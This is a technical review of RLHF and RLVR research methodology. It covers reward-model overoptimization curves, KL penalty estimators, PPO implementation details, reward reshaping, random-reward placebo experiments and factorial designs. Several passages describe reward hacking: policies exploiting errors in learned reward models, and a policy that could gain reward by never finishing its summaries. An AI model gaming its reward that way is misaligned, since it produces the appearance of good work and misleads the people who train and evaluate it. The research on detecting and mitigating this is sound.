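The constants $a$ and $c$, written α and β in the paper, differ between the two methods and are unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-N, the KL distance is exactly $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats, the unit of KL distance) and confirmed its prediction up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The RL curve can't be right very close to the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

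Both curves rise and then fall, peaking at $d = a/(2c)$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/c-1}$ for RL. The gain falls back to zero at 4 times the peak's KL distance for best-of-N and at about 7.4 times for RL.

For RL, $a$ was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while $c$ fell smoothly as the size increased. Under the fitted curve, the benefit of replacing a small reward model with a large one is therefore

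$$R_{\text{large}}(d) - R_{\text{small}}(d) = (c_{\text{small}} - c_{\text{large}})\; d\log d$$

The factor $d\log d$ is 1.4 at a KL distance of 4 nats, 8.0 at 25 nats and 23.0 at 100 nats, so the same swap of reward models has nearly three times as much effect at 100 nats as at 25. Two teams could test the same pair of reward models and disagree about whether reward model size matters only because one team trained for longer.

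More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training for four epochs on the same data did not help, but using four times as much data did, so the benefit came from the data and not from extra training steps. A larger, 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization but reached its peak at almost the same KL distance.

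RL needed a far larger KL distance than best-of-N to achieve the same gain, so KL distance is a poor way to compare optimization methods. The two methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against the reward model's score instead, and RL reached a higher peak in gold reward.

### Is the penalty just early stopping?

None of those RL runs had a KL penalty. In a separate experiment with one policy and one reward model, Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, as stopping it early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably raise gold reward. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

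If the finding holds generally, β and the length of training are largely interchangeable, and a low β does little harm as long as training stops in time. Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. Their KL distance typically stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, and they suspected that it might be unnecessary.

Later work supports the shape of the curves more clearly than it supports the claim about the penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to results from DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward, and the fit had half the error of a quadratic. Wolf and colleagues (2025) saw gold reward collapse at large KL distances. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that raising the KL coefficient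 from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score and raised the policy's win rate. Early stopping could have the same effect, but the paper plots results against training examples, so its curves don't show whether policies at equal KL distance would have been equally good.

Recent evidence shows that a KL penalty can stabilize training, a benefit that stopping early can't replace. In asynchronous training, the policy learns from responses written by an older version of itself, which saves time in large runs. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, and a suitable KL penalty steadied it. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the only reward came at the end of a task. The KL penalty in that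 paper measured distance from the policy that had just written the responses, because the small models were trained from scratch and had no initial policy worth preserving. The two papers' penalties therefore measure distance from different policies, even though they share a name and a symbol.

### Which KL penalty?

Training software estimates KL distance from sampled responses. Shah and colleagues compared two common estimators, K1 $= -\log u$ and K3 $= u - 1 - \log u$, where $u = \pi_0/\pi$ for a sampled token. Both give the right distance on average, but training depends on the gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimate is right.

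| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Gradient averages zero, often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Gradient of a different penalty, stable training |

Putting the K1 estimate of the KL in the loss adds noise to the gradient but applies no penalty on average. A policy's probabilities always add up to one, so the changes cancel. If a paper reports β = 0.1 with this setup, its model was in effect trained at β = 0.

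GRPO usually includes the K3 estimate of the KL penalty in the loss. Its gradient is that of a KL divergence with the trained and initial policies swapped, as Vojnovic and Yun also found. The standard penalty mainly discourages responses that the initial policy rarely gave, while the swapped one mainly discourages abandoning responses that the initial policy often gave.

Shah and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with RLOO. K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss for both models. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on math and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, it was 16% on math and 4% on college science.

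In both stable setups, a lower β gave better math results, the opposite of what Fu and colleagues saw. The best β depends partly on the reward, which probably explains the difference. Shah and colleagues used a program that checks answers, so a higher reward meant more correct answers, while Fu and colleagues used a learned reward model with errors that the policy could exploit.

### Details inside PPO

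Two PPO implementations can also produce different policies from the same reward model at the same β. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts and listed more than 20 implementation details that can cause such differences.

The reward model was trained only on finished text, so the program gives a fixed reward of −1 to summaries that never reach an end marker. It also shifts the reward model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero. Such a shift doesn't change the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, but here it determines how −1 compares with the scores of finished summaries. If finished summaries typically scored −4, a policy could raise its reward by never finishing.

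Another option, reward whitening, divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. It led to shorter summaries and a lower win rate. Policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well on summaries of similar length, so most of the difference in win rate seems to come from length. Huang and colleagues also turn off dropout because it randomly disables parts of the network during training, which makes token probabilities irreproducible and the KL penalty unreliable.

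The experiments used four random seeds for each model size. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs ended at KL distances of about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The PPO objective, which includes the KL penalty, rose in both runs. The reward models may be as much a cause as PPO's instability, because they were also trained with different seeds, and the 1-billion-parameter ones agreed with GPT-3.5 on fewer than half of the test pairs. A policy that raised such a reward model's score could do badly with GPT-3.5 even if PPO worked perfectly.

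### One reward model, reshaped

Fu and colleagues changed how PPO uses a reward model's scores without changing the model's ranking of responses. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the score $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response from the initial policy. This is the probability the reward model assigns to the new response being preferred over the reference. By default, they average this probability over ten reference responses.

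For a given prompt, a higher score always gives a higher PAR reward, so pairwise accuracy stays the same and best-of-N would pick the same response. But after one epoch of PPO with Gemma2-2B, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of length-controlled comparisons with the initial policy on AlpacaEval 2, while the policy trained with PAR won 70.8%.

Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's benefit to the reward's upper limit and to its shape, which rises fast at first and then levels off. Part of the benefit may come from scale, because shrinking the reward strengthens the KL penalty relative to it, as raising the KL coefficient β would. The sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼, so PAR shrinks every gap between scores at least fourfold. With β still at 0.005, the penalty is at least four times as strong relative to the reward. Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1, which has a similar effect, reached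 67.0%. Rescaling them by a running mean and standard deviation failed almost completely, so a change of scale doesn't always help. A run on raw scores with β retuned would show how much of PAR's lead is due to scale.

The second half of the study partly crosses four base models with four algorithms: PPO, GRPO, DPO and A2C (advantage actor–critic). A2C has a value function like PPO's but no limit on the size of updates. The table shows final win rates against the initial policy for PAR and for raw scores.

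| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | PAR prevented a gradual decline | 40% raw, 74% PAR | Both stable | No reward to shape |
| Gemma2-9B | PAR prevented a fall to zero | PAR prevented a fall to zero | Both declined slightly | No reward to shape |
| Llama3.1-8B | PAR prevented a collapse | Both stable | 52% raw, 62% PAR | No reward to shape |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improved | Both stable | 84% raw, 81% PAR | No reward to shape |

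With only 256 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the small reversal in the last row could be due to chance. The large differences between the other cells are less likely to be. The same change to the reward fixed some failing runs and made no visible difference to others.

Fu and colleagues think PAR helps mainly by stabilizing the value function, which GRPO lacks. The Llama results don't fit this explanation well, since PAR helped Llama under GRPO but not under A2C. Another possible reason for PAR's smaller effect under GRPO is that group normalization cancels any overall shrinking of the scores, so PAR can't strengthen the KL penalty the way it can under PPO.

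The design can't distinguish between these explanations, because the learning rate and the length of training differ between cells. For Qwen, the policy's learning rate was 20 times higher under GRPO than under PPO. Under PPO, Gemma2-2B trained five times as long as the other models, which gave it more time to overoptimize. Each base model also had its own reward model, trained from that base, so a difference between rows could come from the base model or the reward model. Only the comparisons between PAR and raw scores within a cell isolate the effect of reshaping the reward, because both use the same reward model and training settings.

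## How much of the outcome comes from the base model and the prompts?

Fu and colleagues' design couldn't separate the effect of the base model from that of the reward model. One way to separate them is to train with a reward that carries no information, like a placebo in a drug trial. Any improvement that remains must come from the base model, the prompts, the optimizer or chance.

The simplest placebo is a coin flip. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that if each reward is random and independent of the prompt, the response and all earlier training, then

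$$I(R_t;\, C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward, $C_t$ is whether the response is correct, $H_t$ is the training history and $X_t$ is the prompt. The mutual information $I$ is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. Replacing the answer key with a wrong one would therefore not change the training.

A random reward has the same average for every response, so the reward factor cancels in the exact solution for the ideal policy, and $\pi^* = \pi_0$. If random rewards change a policy in a consistent direction, the cause must be how the optimizer departs from its objective.

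With a placebo run, the gain from training on the true reward splits into two parts:

$$Y_{\text{true}} - Y_{\text{start}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{start}})}_{\text{placebo effect}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{true}} - Y_{\text{random}})}_{\text{effect of information}}$$

Unlike a sugar pill, random-reward training can do real damage. The effect of information is then larger than the whole gain.

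Nearly all the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and usually gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. None of the placebo experiments below used a learned reward model.

### Random rewards on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 math problems in MATH-500.

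| Reward | What earns a point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The initial model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | An answer matching a label known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

The placebo effect is thus 21.4 of the 29.1 points, or 74%. Only the random reward counts as a placebo, because the others all depend on what the model writes, as Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* points out. Even the incorrect labels carry some information, because they are wrong answers that were plausible to the model, and many are close to the right ones.

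Reward probabilities from 0.1% to 70% all led to similar gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. With a probability of zero, nothing changed, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses.

On Llama and OLMo models, spurious rewards made little difference or lowered the score, and the OLMo models improved substantially only with the true reward. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and OLMo2-7B, a model with open training data, at 9.0%. Researchers who tested only Qwen, without a placebo run, could have credited the whole gain to the reward.

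### What random rewards change in Qwen

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points to overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

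Shao and colleagues also changed the behavior directly by making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points. It lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and OLMo2-7B's by 1.2, so making code more common helps only a model that already uses it well. Code is only part of the explanation, though. When the team withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 scores as much as before.

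Shao and colleagues point to clipping as the reason random rewards can favor code. Clipping is the rule in GRPO that cancels further changes once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the response was written. Suppose the limits are 20% above and below that value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach, but it can fall below its lower limit of 68%. Clipping then blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time.

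Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain in 650 steps, although some seeds improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to Mao and colleagues' summary, it argues that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses that a random reward could reinforce, so random rewards damage it less. Both accounts attribute the gain to the initial policy and the optimizer together.

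### Memorized answers, prompts or a good fit?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem word for word.

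That is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from memory. To test this, the team generated fresh arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Accuracy improved steadily with the correct reward. Training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement with random rewards, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

However, the fresh problems also differ from MATH-500 in that their answers have many decimals. The model so rarely gets one exactly right that the team had to replace the usual pass-or-fail reward with one for being close. Random rewards might have failed because the problems were new to the model or because they were too hard for it. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, a mathematics competition, are ambiguous in the same way. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points, compared with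 15.3 for the true reward. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Part of the gain may also be an artifact of a low starting score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's question, substantially lowers the Qwen base models' accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to its accuracy without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raises this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as random-reward training did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before a paper claims training improved reasoning, it should at least show a larger gain than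 ordinary prompting can produce without training.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose that the outcome depends on how well the model's existing abilities fit the task. They measure fit by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Their best test is Operation, a group of puzzles from the KOR-Bench reasoning benchmark. Both models had a high pass@k on these puzzles, and neither could complete any truncated puzzle from memory.

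| Model and task | Start | Placebo effect | Gain with true reward | Effect of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | +16.7 | +30.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | −5.7 | +6.1 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | +26.4 | +55.2 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | +8.8 | +15.6 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH (mixed reasoning) | 45.2 | −12.5 | +17.5 | 30.0 |

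Random rewards helped both models on Operation, so a placebo effect doesn't require contamination and isn't unique to Qwen. On MATH-500, the gain with the true reward was five times as large for Qwen as for Llama, but the effect of information was about the same. So most of the difference between the two models' gains came from the placebo effect.

The fit explanation may be incomplete. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score on the SynLogic puzzles from 1.5 to 10.2, although *Mirage or Method?* classifies that task as a poor fit. The models for the logic tasks were trained on SynLogic puzzles rather than Operation ones, so some of the improvement on Operation may come from general changes such as answering in the right format.

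*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorized answers inside the network. It intervenes on individual layers and neurons and finds that middle layers retrieve a stored answer and later layers adapt to it. But it assumes that a question had leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That is a reasonable way to find cases to study, but it can't show what share of the newly solved questions the model had memorized. Contamination probably explains part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. It can't explain the gains on Operation, or the gains Mao and colleagues observed on newly generated problems.

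### Identical responses and identical rewards

In an ordinary run, each base model trains on responses it writes itself, so changing the model also changes the training data. Mao and colleagues removed this difference by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B on the same responses. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining (after 3.9 trillion tokens), and the other came after 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, a stage with better and more task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and the team assigned them random rewards. Both checkpoints then trained on each set for 500 updates, in 16 paired runs. The team measured accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems.

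| Who wrote the responses | Who trained on them | Start | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Pretrained | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretrained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-trained | Pretrained | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-trained | Mid-trained | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-trained checkpoint gained more than the pretrained one from the same responses and rewards, so response quality can't be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues conclude that the checkpoint being trained also matters. The response source made a difference of 9.2 points for the mid-trained checkpoint and 2.3 points for the pretrained one.

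The gains were uneven across runs. One run reached 80% and accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points in the second row, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The evidence is firmer with the mid-trained checkpoint's responses, where no single run dominates the mean.

The comparison also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or in odds. With the mid-trained checkpoint's responses, mean accuracy rose from 2.5% to 5.4% for one learner and from 13.5% to 27.2% for the other. The odds of a correct answer rose by factors of 2.2 and 2.4, respectively. The two learners may have responded about equally strongly, with the one that started higher gaining more percentage points, as in the two-response example with an old and a new base model.

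Starting accuracy can't be the only property of the base model that matters, though. Two other OLMo checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but after the same training with true rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

Mao and colleagues also ran training in which the checkpoints generated their own responses, as in a normal run. Early in pretraining, neither the true reward nor a random reward helped. At the end of pretraining, the true reward added 79.5 points on average and the random reward 4.3. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, about 0.1% of all training tokens so far, the random reward added 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, and the effect didn't last. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The effect of a random reward at one checkpoint may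 therefore not hold at another checkpoint of the same model.

### A response that never appears cannot earn a reward

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, manipulated the base model directly. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce a chosen movie quote more often and another to avoid it, then trained all the copies with a reward for writing the exact quote. The table gives the probability of the quote before and after this reward training.

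| Model | Raised beforehand | Unchanged | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

With the same reward throughout, results ranged from complete failure to complete success. The largest model failed without help because it never wrote the quote. This is the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns only from what it tries. Clay and colleagues relate it to the coverage principle, the idea that pretraining makes later training possible by giving good responses a non-negligible probability.

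For a pass-or-fail reward, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. At $p = 3.52\%$ it is about 11 times as high as at 0.31%. If GRPO samples 16 responses at a time, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

which is 44% in the one case and 5% in the other. When all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the group teaches the policy nothing. At $p = 0$ this happens every time.

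Partial credit can solve the problem by rewarding responses for being on the right track. Clay and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem. In one arm, only the correct final answer earned a reward. In the other, a language model judge also gave credit for each of five correct intermediate results.

| Base model | Before training | Final answer only | Partial credit | Effect of partial credit |
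|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success raised beforehand | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% | +0.8 |
| Unchanged | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% | +82.0 |
| Success suppressed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The same change of reward added 82 points with one base model and almost nothing with the other two. One of those two had little room to improve. The other, the suppressed model, earned more partial credit as training went on but never reached the final answer. Suppression may have damaged the model in other ways, so this row doesn't isolate the effect of a low starting probability. Still, an experimenter who tried only one of the three could have concluded that the reward design was crucial or that it was irrelevant, depending on the model.

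### Narrow and broad prompts

In a separate experiment, Clay and colleagues tested each of two unmanipulated model families with each of two sets of policy prompts, using random rewards throughout. The OLMo 3 results come from its supervised-fine-tuned checkpoint.

| Base model | 100 math prompts | 10,000 broader prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math scores rose | Little gain on MATH, a decline on AMC (harder math) |
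| OLMo 3 | Math (GSM8K) fell from 86% to about 32%; general knowledge and instruction following fell by 2 to 3 points | All three collapsed |

Clay and colleagues suggest that repeating a few prompts makes a policy more likely to give the answers it already tends to give, which helps when those answers are mostly right and hurts when they aren't. But on broad prompts, random rewards reinforce any response to any prompt and gradually erase what the model has learned.

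The paper concludes that the effect of spurious rewards depends entirely on the prompts, but its results contradict this. With 100 math prompts, one model improved and the other lost more than 50 points on GSM8K, so the base model matters at least as much. The narrow and broad prompt sets also differ in size and, for Qwen, in topic. The narrow set has a hundredth as many prompts, so each one comes up far more often, and Qwen's broad set was general conversations instead of math. A set of 10,000 math prompts would help separate the effect of the number of prompts from the effect of their topic.

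Prompts can have an effect even when they contain no question. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint that started at 20.5% accuracy. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. With random tokens alone, accuracy always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction seems to be enough to bring out mathematical habits, which random rewards can then strengthen.

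### What carries over to learned reward models

The exploration argument should carry over to learned reward models, because a reward model can only score responses that the policy writes. It also fits Razin and colleagues' finding that the best choice of reward model can change with the initial policy. But a learned reward model gives something like partial credit, since it assigns a score to every response. A policy that never writes an excellent answer can still improve by small steps, so a low starting probability of excellent answers may matter less than it does with a program that checks final answers.

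Whether those steps are useful depends on the quality of the scores. Clay and colleagues' judge used a list of correct intermediate results for a single problem. A learned reward model might instead give partial credit for length or a confident tone.

Memorized answers should matter less for open-ended requests, which have no single right answer to recall, but format could matter just as much. If people or an automated judge prefer a certain style and the base model already tends to use it, a run with uninformative rewards could raise the policy's win rate. The size of this placebo effect probably also depends on the KL penalty.

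The closest evidence on learned reward models comes from the RewardBench 2 experiments, where PPO with good reward models clearly improved the Tulu policy, while reward models trained on flipped labels improved it little or made it worse. Most of the gain in that setting evidently required a reasonably good reward model. However, flipped labels are a poor control because they train the reward model to prefer worse responses, whereas a random reward is neutral.

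The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as a control in future work. For a learned reward model, shuffling its scores among the responses to each prompt would be a better control than random rewards from coin flips. Shuffling removes any link between a response and its score but keeps the scale and spread of the scores, so the KL penalty starts out equally strong relative to the reward. This works with methods such as RLOO and GRPO, which sample several responses per prompt.

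Shuffling the reward scores would also help in pipelines where each new base model comes with a new reward model. Shuffled scores no longer depend on which response is better, so a difference between base models in the placebo runs would come mostly from the policies.

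## How does a factorial experiment separate the components?

A shuffled-reward run shows how much the information in a reward affects the outcome, but only for the base model, optimizer and prompts in that run. The effect may shrink, vanish or change sign when one of them is changed. A factorial experiment tests for such changes in the effect. The experimenter chooses several components to vary (the factors) and two or more settings for each (the levels), then trains a policy with every combination of settings (the cells).

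### The case against one factor at a time

Most ablations start from a baseline and change one component at a time. Agricultural researchers used to do the same, on the principle that they should ask nature one question at a time. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, Fisher (1926) rejected this principle and recommended "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire".

Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, illustrated the problem with an imaginary dispute. One researcher tests fertilizers on the crop variety that seems best, while another compares varieties at a standard dose of fertilizer. After three years the second researcher finds a better variety, and nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. The first researcher can object that the varieties were compared at a dose no farmer will use. Similarly, results from testing reward models on a single base model may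 not apply to other base models.

Yates also gave data from a real trial on peas. Six plots with no fertilizer yielded 317.3 pounds in total, six with nitrogen 365.1, six with potash 307.5 and six with both 327.1. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. The difference between these effects was not statistically significant, but if it was real, a researcher who gave potash to every plot while testing nitrogen would have wrongly concluded that nitrogen was nearly useless.

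A factorial design also uses every run to estimate every effect, so all 24 plots help to measure both the effect of nitrogen and the effect of potash. With $N$ runs and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, every effect in a two-level factorial has a variance of $4\sigma^2/N$, however many factors there are. A one-at-a-time study of $K$ factors divides its runs among $K+1$ arms and needs $(K+1)N/2$ runs for the same precision. For three factors that means 16 runs instead of 8, and for five factors 96 instead of 32.

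This comparison is fairest when the factors don't interact. If they do, the experimenter may want the effect of one factor at a particular level of another. Only half the runs can be used to estimate that effect, so its standard error is $\sqrt2$ times as large as that of an estimate using all the runs.

### Main effects and interactions

Code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1. A cell is then a list of signs $z = (z_1,\dots,z_K)$, and $\bar Y(z)$ is the average outcome in that cell. The main effect of factor $k$ and its interaction with factor $j$ are

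$$\tau_k = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}}\sum_z z_k\,\bar Y(z), \qquad \tau_{jk} = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}}\sum_z z_j z_k\,\bar Y(z)$$

A factor's main effect is the average of the cells at its high level minus the average of the cells at its low level. The interaction between two factors is half the difference between one factor's effect when the other is high and its effect when the other is low. Equivalently, each cell gets a plus sign for a factor at its high level and a minus sign for a factor at its low level, and the interaction is the average of the cells whose two signs multiply to plus minus the average of the rest. A three-factor interaction is calculated the same way from the product of three signs. Yates halved interactions so that they have the same precision as main effects, and the figures below follow that convention.

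In the earlier example with two base models, reward model B added 45.9 points on the old base model and 22.2 on the new one. The main effect of the reward model is the average of these, 34.0 points. The interaction is −11.9, half of the −23.7 given in that example. The main effect of the base model is 38.1 points. The two main effects add up to the 72.1-point gap between the laboratories because each one averages over the two orders of making the changes. This is a consistent way to divide the gap, but it's still a convention.

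An interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. In the same example, reward model B raises the log-odds of a right answer by 2 more than A does on both base models, so the interaction disappears on that scale. Yates warned that the assumption of additive effects comes from the statistician and not from the data. An interaction in which the effect changes sign is more robust, because the reversal remains on any scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

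Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin (2012), in *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model*, define these effects for individual experimental units. Unit $i$ has a potential outcome $Y_i(z)$ for each of the $2^K$ cells, and the experimenter observes only one of them. In RLHF a unit can be a random seed. If one factor is the reward model, with levels $r$ and $r'$, its main effect is

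$$\tau_R = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}}\sum_c \big[\bar Y(r',c) - \bar Y(r,c)\big]$$

where $c$ runs over all combinations of the other factors. This is the total effect of swapping reward models, averaged over every setting in the experiment.

When the experimenter assigns units to cells at random, with $m$ units in each, the observed cell averages give an unbiased estimate of any factorial effect. Dasgupta and colleagues show that its variance is

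$$\frac{1}{2^{2(K-1)}\,m}\sum_z S^2(z) \;-\; \frac{S_\tau^2}{N}$$

$S^2(z)$ is the variance between units in cell $z$, and $S_\tau^2$ is the variance of the effect across units. No experiment can measure $S_\tau^2$, and leaving it out makes the intervals slightly too wide. The formula allows some cells to be noisier than others, which suits RLHF because training may be unstable in only some cells. But estimating $S^2(z)$ requires at least two runs per cell.

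Some statisticians don't find potential outcomes useful for factorial experiments. *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments* is by a statistician who had designed experiments in agriculture and other fields for 40 years without using potential outcomes. For training runs, whether to use them makes little practical difference, since a linear model of the outcome gives the same estimates.

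Running the cells of a factorial experiment in random order guards against mistaking some other change for the effect of a factor. On a barley field laid out at the Rothamsted research station in 1852, each form of nitrogen had its own strip of land, so, as Yates pointed out, a gradient in the soil could look like an effect of nitrogen. Similarly, if a laboratory runs all the cells with large reward models last, after a software update, the effect of the update could look like an effect of reward model size.

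### Eight policies from one experiment

Ivison and colleagues trained the same 13B policy with PPO in all eight combinations of reward model size, reward model data and policy prompts. They published the results but did not analyze them as a three-factor experiment.

| Reward model | Reward data | Policy prompts | GSM8K (math) | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
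| 13B | UltraFeedback | Mixed | 54.5 | 47.8 | 61.9 |
| 13B | Mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.0 | 46.8 | 61.6 |
| 13B | Mixture | Mixed | 50.5 | 43.8 | 60.9 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 47.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B | UltraFeedback | Mixed | 56.5 | 48.4 | 62.4 |
| 70B | Mixture | UltraFeedback | 51.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 |
| 70B | Mixture | Mixed | 52.0 | 44.9 | 61.1 |

For size, the four 70B cells have a mean overall score of 62.025 and the four 13B cells one of 61.65, so the main effect is +0.375. The same arithmetic gives the other effects:

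| Effect | GSM8K | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (13B to 70B) | +2.25 | +0.15 | +0.38 |
| Data (UltraFeedback to mixture) | −4.25 | −2.40 | −0.98 |
| Prompts (UltraFeedback to mixed) | 0.00 | −0.75 | −0.53 |
| Size × data | −1.25 | +0.05 | −0.18 |
| Size × prompts | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.03 |
| Data × prompts | 0.00 | −1.35 | −0.18 |
| Size × data × prompts | +1.00 | +0.20 | +0.03 |

The reward model's training data has the largest effect on all three measures. On GSM8K, the larger reward model adds 3.5 points when both sizes are trained on UltraFeedback and 1.0 when both are trained on the mixture. On coding, mixed prompts raise the score by 0.6 points with the UltraFeedback reward models but lower it by 2.1 with the mixture ones. The main effect of −0.75 is the average of these two effects, so it is a poor estimate of either.

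A one-at-a-time study could have been misleading here. Starting from the first row, the measured GSM8K effects would have been +5.0 for size, −2.0 for data and +1.5 for prompts. Adding these up predicts a score of 57.5 with all three changes, but the actual score was 52.0.

### What one run per cell cannot show

With a single run in each cell, a real interaction can't be distinguished from random variation between runs. For example, the main effect of prompts on GSM8K is the average of +1.5, −0.5, −1.5 and +0.5. The prompts may help some reward models and hurt others, or all four numbers may be noise.

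Ivison and colleagues ran only one setup twice. The difference between those two runs gives an estimated standard deviation of about 0.35 between runs, which would give each effect on the overall average a standard error of 0.25. But a standard deviation estimated from a single pair is very uncertain. A 95% interval that accounts for this extends about 3.2 points either side of each estimated effect, which is wider than any effect on the average.

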